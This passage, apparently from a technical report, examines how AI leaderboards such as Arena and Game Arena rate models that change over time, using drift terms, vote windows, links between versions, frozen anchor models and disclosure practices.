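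The two sides also disagreed about how much of the voting involves open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The researchers attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with open weights only, for a total of 38.6%.

More comparisons also give a developer more prompts to learn from. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version scored slightly lower than the version without Arena data on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so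 the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The result does suggest that developers with more Arena data can improve on prompts like Arena's without improving in general.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026. Once a model is public, its developer can no longer stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard and usually has more.

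Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes, though its rules do not specify how many. The rules address the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score published before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

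Arena may retire a model from voting if it is no longer available, if its series has a newer model, or if several developers offer models that are cheaper and strictly better. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, which helps keep the public models connected.

The April rules mention showing new and leading models more often. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that example but still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

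Arena has not adopted the two main proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to a small number of versions, such as three at a time. Neither set of rules requires anyone to disclose how many versions a developer tried, so a reader who sees a preliminary score cannot tell whether it was the best of two or the best of 50. If the versions were identical and had 3,000 votes each, luck would raise the best score by an average of 4 points in the first case and 14 in the second.

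## How should a changing set of models be rated?

A leaderboard can use different rating designs for different entries. Some entries are dated versions with fixed weights, while others are service names whose owners can update the model at any time. The table gives a design for each kind of change. It uses the earlier formula for the standard error of a rating after n votes, 347/√n points.

| What changes | Suitable design | Cost in votes |
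|---|---|---|
| A developer announces a new version | New entry in a fixed-skill fit | 1,200 new votes for a standard error of 10 points, 4,800 for 5 points |
| A hosted model may change without notice | Drift term, or a window of recent votes | Old votes stop helping, so with a window of 11,000 votes the standard error stays at 3.3 points |
| The prompt mix shifts | Separate strengths for each category, combined with fixed weights | 16% more votes in the earlier coding example |
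| The mix of voters shifts | Fixed weights for groups of voters, or a term for each judge | 44% more votes if a group casts 10% of votes but counts for 30%; judge terms need dozens of votes per judge |

The percentages come from a general rule. If the leaderboard gives each category or group a fixed weight, the number of votes it needs for the same precision grows by the factor

Σ (fixed weight)² / (actual share of votes)

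In the coding example, coding prompts made up 50% of votes but counted for 30%, so the factor is 0.3²/0.5 + 0.7²/0.5 = 1.16.

Category terms must be specific to each model. Fang and colleagues describe a general form in which the circumstances of a comparison can add a term to each side's strength. Both models answer the same prompt, so a coding term shared by all models would cancel out. Each model therefore needs separate strengths for coding and chat, so 427 models would need 854 ratings.

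### A window or a drift term?

For a hosted name that may change, the simplest method is to fit only its latest W votes. A short window is noisy, and a long one takes longer to clear out votes on the previous version. If the model changes by about δ points once every M votes, the average squared error is

347²/W + δ²W/(3M)

which is smallest when W = 347 · √(3M)/δ. Take the earlier case of a model with 10,000 votes a month and a 20-point change after every 140,000 votes. Its best window is about 11,000 votes, or five weeks, and the typical error is 4.6 points. Glicko with a well-chosen drift variance would have a typical error of 4.3 points, so the window is almost as good and much easier to explain.

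The best window depends on how many votes a model gets. At 1,000 votes a month, it would be about 3,600 votes, or about three and a half months of voting. Coulom warns that when some players play more often than others, there is no good way to choose one rate for discounting old games.

Applying a window to every model would also waste data. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,375 votes in mid-November, enough for a standard error of 1.2 points if its weights and settings have stayed the same. An 11,000-vote window would raise the error to 3.3 points. The operator can instead set the drift to zero for fixed versions and allow it only for names whose underlying model may change. Duffield and colleagues give all players the same drift to keep their presentation simple, but note that their model can usually accommodate differences between players.

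### Linking a new version to its predecessor

A new entry starts with no votes, even if the update was minor. A compromise is to assume that the new version is probably about as strong as the old one:

strength of new version = strength of old version + jump

The jump comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the jump variance. This resembles Glicko's random walk, except that strength changes only when a new version appears.

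Suppose τ = 30 and the old rating has a standard error of 5 points. Before any votes, the new version's expected rating equals the old one, with a variance of 30² + 5² = 925. Then 500 votes arrive and, on their own, put the new version 50 points lower. Their standard error is 347/√500 = 15.5, so their variance is 241. Weighting both pieces of evidence by their precision gives

estimated drop = 50 × 925/(925 + 241) ≈ 40 points

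standard error = 1/√(1/925 + 1/241) ≈ 13.8 points

Without the link, reaching a standard error of 13.8 would take 630 votes, so the link is worth 130 votes. In general, it is worth 347²/(τ² + s²) votes, where s is the standard error of the old rating. This number stays the same as new votes arrive, so the link matters less over time. The table shows the estimates if the new votes alone give a 50-point drop at every vote count.

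| New votes | Standard error without the link | Standard error with the link | Estimated drop with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 26 | 14 |
| 100 | 35 | 23 | 22 |
| 500 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 49 |

With 50 votes, the link nearly halves the standard error. With 10,000 it makes almost no difference.

The link can mislead if the jump is large. If the new version is really 100 points weaker, the linked estimate after 500 votes will show a drop of only 79 points on average. The stated 95% interval will contain the true strength only about 70% of the time. The link reduces the typical error only if the true change is smaller than

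√(2(τ² + s²) + 347²/n)

This limit is 65 points after 50 votes and 46 points after 500. If τ = 30 is right, about 13% of updates exceed the 46-point limit. An operator can check for such a jump before using the link. In this example, the measured drop should typically be within 34 points of zero, so a drop of 50 is unremarkable, but a drop of 100 would be a good reason to remove the link.

The result also depends heavily on τ. The operator can estimate it from past updates by averaging the squared rating changes and subtracting the part due to sampling error. The GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus updates described earlier changed ratings by 27, 6, 3 and 9 points, which suggests a τ of 15 or less. With τ = 15, the link would be worth about 480 votes and the estimated drop would be only 25 points. But four updates are too few to settle τ, and other kinds of change can have much larger effects.

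Arena's researchers have already described most of what such a link requires. In the extended fit of Angelopoulos and colleagues, a competitor's strength can be the sum of several components, and a penalty discourages large values. An operator could set each new version's strength to its predecessor's strength plus a separate jump, and penalize only the square of the jump. This is equivalent to assuming the normal distribution above.

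### Do near-identical models follow the usual curve?

Direct votes between a model's old and new versions can exaggerate the gap between them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes. Leaving out ties, they found that votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry would predict if the rating gap were 37% larger, so a 50-point gap would look like one of 68 or 69 points. For example, based on their ratings, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of 229 votes.

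The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides more votes. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 76%, and the estimate falls to 19% when ties count as half a win. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction but cannot on its own confirm the effect for versions.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried a correction with four to six parameters. It improved predictions of held-out votes, but when they applied it unchanged to new releases, the gain in head-to-head predictions was too small to confirm. It is safer to rate the new version mainly on votes comparing it with a range of other models, and to publish its direct results against its predecessor separately.

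### How game-playing AI links versions

OpenAI used a simpler link while training its agents for the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each new agent started with its predecessor's final TrueSkill rating, then played 750 games against reference agents of similar strength, whose ratings stayed constant. The final pool had 83 reference agents, from one that played at random to the one that beat the world champions.

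OpenAI did not estimate how much an agent's strength usually changed between versions. If every agent started with the standard deviation listed in the paper, its starting rating carried less weight than one game between equally strong agents. After 750 games, the starting rating would have had almost no effect on the result. It was probably most useful for choosing suitable opponents from the first game onward.

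The researchers also found that reference agents could go out of date. When the game changed, they updated the old agents' code so that those agents could still play, but newer agents had an advantage because they had trained on the current version. An anchor model on a chatbot leaderboard can go out of date in a similar way. If people start asking about events after its training ended, it will lose more votes even though its weights haven't changed.

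### Testing for drift with frozen models

Anchor models can reveal changes in the prompts or the judges, because their own weights stay fixed. A test for such drift has four steps:

1. Choose anchors with different strengths and specialities, and have them face one another in every period.
2. Fit each period separately, using only votes between anchors.
3. Subtract the anchors' average rating from each rating, so that both periods have the same zero point.
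4. Check whether the anchors' ratings changed by more than sampling error would explain.

For m anchors that face each other equally often and receive n votes each per period, the test statistic is

Q = m · n · Σ(change in rating)² / (2 · 347² · (m − 1))

If nothing has changed, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten anchors and 5,000 votes each per period, chance alone typically moves a rating by about 6 points. The typical movement across the ten anchors would exceed 8.6 points by chance only 5% of the time.

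In the 2024 data that Bakshi and colleagues studied, results varied 1.71 times as much as they would if votes were independent and followed Bradley–Terry probabilities. Allowing for this extra variation raises the threshold for real votes from 8.6 to about 11 points.

The test uses 25,000 votes per period, since each vote counts for two anchors. Arena's text leaderboard has averaged roughly 220,000 votes a month since May 2023, so a quarterly test would take about 4% of its votes. The pattern of movement can then suggest a cause:

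| What happens to the anchors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One falls and the others keep their distances | The provider is running that model differently |
| Those that are good at coding rise together | More coding prompts |
| All the gaps shrink in proportion | More careless votes, or more votes that both answers are bad |

A good result does not rule out every shift, since a rise in coding prompts would go undetected if the anchors were all equally good at coding.

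Ratings should be anchored to frozen models rather than to the average of all current models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the share of votes that both answers were bad rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although the average model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against that of May 2023. Voters' standards had risen, but improvements in the models largely hid the change. Votes on frozen models revealed it, and there was plenty of data because 70% of all votes were between models with fixed versions.

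### A scale held in place by 15 unchanged models

Google DeepMind and Kaggle use unchanged models to keep the rating scale fixed in Game Arena, where AI agents play ten games including chess, poker and bargaining. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39 in six rounds of additions, up to 11 November 2026. The researchers assume each model's strength is constant when they fit ratings to the results, and they give each game the same total weight. After each round, they shift all the ratings so that 15 unchanged models keep their original average of 165.49.

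The first ratings put the weakest model at zero. If the researchers had kept that rule, every rating would have been 78 points lower in November, because a new weakest model had arrived and older models had improved.

When the researchers update a model's harness (the software that connects it to the games), they enter the model as a new submission. All eight models that received a new harness rose in rating, by 21 to 101 points and 66 on average. Linking the old and new submissions with τ = 30 and a mean of zero would have held most of these ratings too low at first.

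The 15 unchanged models also moved relative to one another:

| Unchanged model | First rating | November rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 247.0 | 248.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 164.1 | 176.8 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |

No model moved more than one place within the group. But the models' ratings typically changed by 12 points, while the published intervals suggest a sampling error of about 5. GPT-5.5's rating fell by almost five standard errors.

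Changing judges cannot explain this, because the outcomes are game results, not human votes. The change in opponents is a more likely cause. One overall rating cannot fully describe a model that is strong at chess and weak at poker, so its rating depends on which models it plays and how often. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding models to the pool, they found that playing more games against close opponents pulled a model's rating towards the middle. The drift test above avoids much of this problem by using only votes between anchors, with the same pairings in both periods.

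Their scheduler saves money by arranging fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. It arranged only 2,081 new matches between existing pairs, about two for each pair of unchanged models in each game. That is too few for a good test of drift, so a leaderboard with such a scheduler should reserve some comparisons for pairs of anchors.

Anchors should also be reasonably close in strength to the models that readers want to compare. KataGo, a Go program, sets its zero at random play, and its later networks have ratings above 13,000. According to lightvector's *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, new games between very old networks can shift the entire scale above them. If the estimate of early progress falls from 2,050 points to 2,000, every later network loses 50 points although its play is the same.

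### Choosing K or the drift variance

The operator can also choose K or the length of a window with the earlier method for drift variance, which keeps the value that best predicts each new batch of votes. The operator should choose the value on an early part of the record and check it on a separate, later part, as Coulom did for Go.

The method has a firm basis in probability. As Duffield and colleagues note, the likelihood of a whole record is a product of successive predictions:

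P(all votes) = P(vote 1) × P(vote 2 given vote 1) × P(vote 3 given votes 1 and 2) × …

The drift variance with the lowest total log loss is therefore also the one that makes the whole record most likely.

A random split of the votes cannot replace this test, because it lets a method use votes cast after the ones it has to predict. Suppose a model changes on 1 June, and the operator holds back a random quarter of all votes. The remaining votes include many from later in June, so a method that fits a separate rating for each month can predict the held-back June votes well. On 1 June, that method would have had no June votes to fit. A current leaderboard needs ratings that work before later votes arrive.

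Small differences in accuracy between drift variance settings take many votes to detect. If one setting typically misjudges the gap between two models by 5 points and another by 10, it takes about 40,000 votes to tell the settings apart at the 95% level. Few models have that many votes, so the operator will usually have to choose one drift variance for a group of similar services.

When prompts shift, the drift variance that gives the best predictions can overstate how much model updates change ratings. Frozen anchors can partly correct for this. Suppose the best predictions come from a drift of 10 points a month for hosted models and 6 for anchors. The anchors' weights have not changed, so their drift must come from other sources. If those sources affect hosted models equally and independently of model updates, the updates account for √(10² − 6²) = 8 points a month.

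### What should a leaderboard publish?

Readers need enough information to tell which design a leaderboard used and whether it suited the changes that occurred. For each entry, that means:

- **Version and settings:** the exact model identifier, the company that hosts it, the reasoning level, any standing instructions or tools, and any fallback model.
- **Dates:** the first and last vote, and every known change to the model or the way it runs.
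- **Votes per period:** monthly totals by opponent and type of prompt, so that readers can see how much of the rating comes from old votes.
- **Intervals:** the uncertainty of each rating and of the gaps between models. In Game Arena, 691 of 741 pairs are clearly separated, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours are.
- **Withdrawals:** when and why a model left, and how many unreleased versions its developer tested.

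The leaderboard should also name its anchors, publish their ratings for each period, and state its tie rule and any drift variance or window. Plomecka and colleagues, for example, list each model's old and new ratings side by side and mark whether the model was unchanged, had a new harness or was newly added. They also name the six models they retired in October 2026 and keep those models' results in the fit.

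Individual votes would allow more thorough checks. The public record that LMSYS released in August 2024 included the time of each vote, the prompt's language and difficulty labels, and a coded identifier for the voter. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) included the time, language and type of task but did not identify voters. Outsiders could use those data to test for drift and fit category terms, but not to check whether individual voters had changed their standards.
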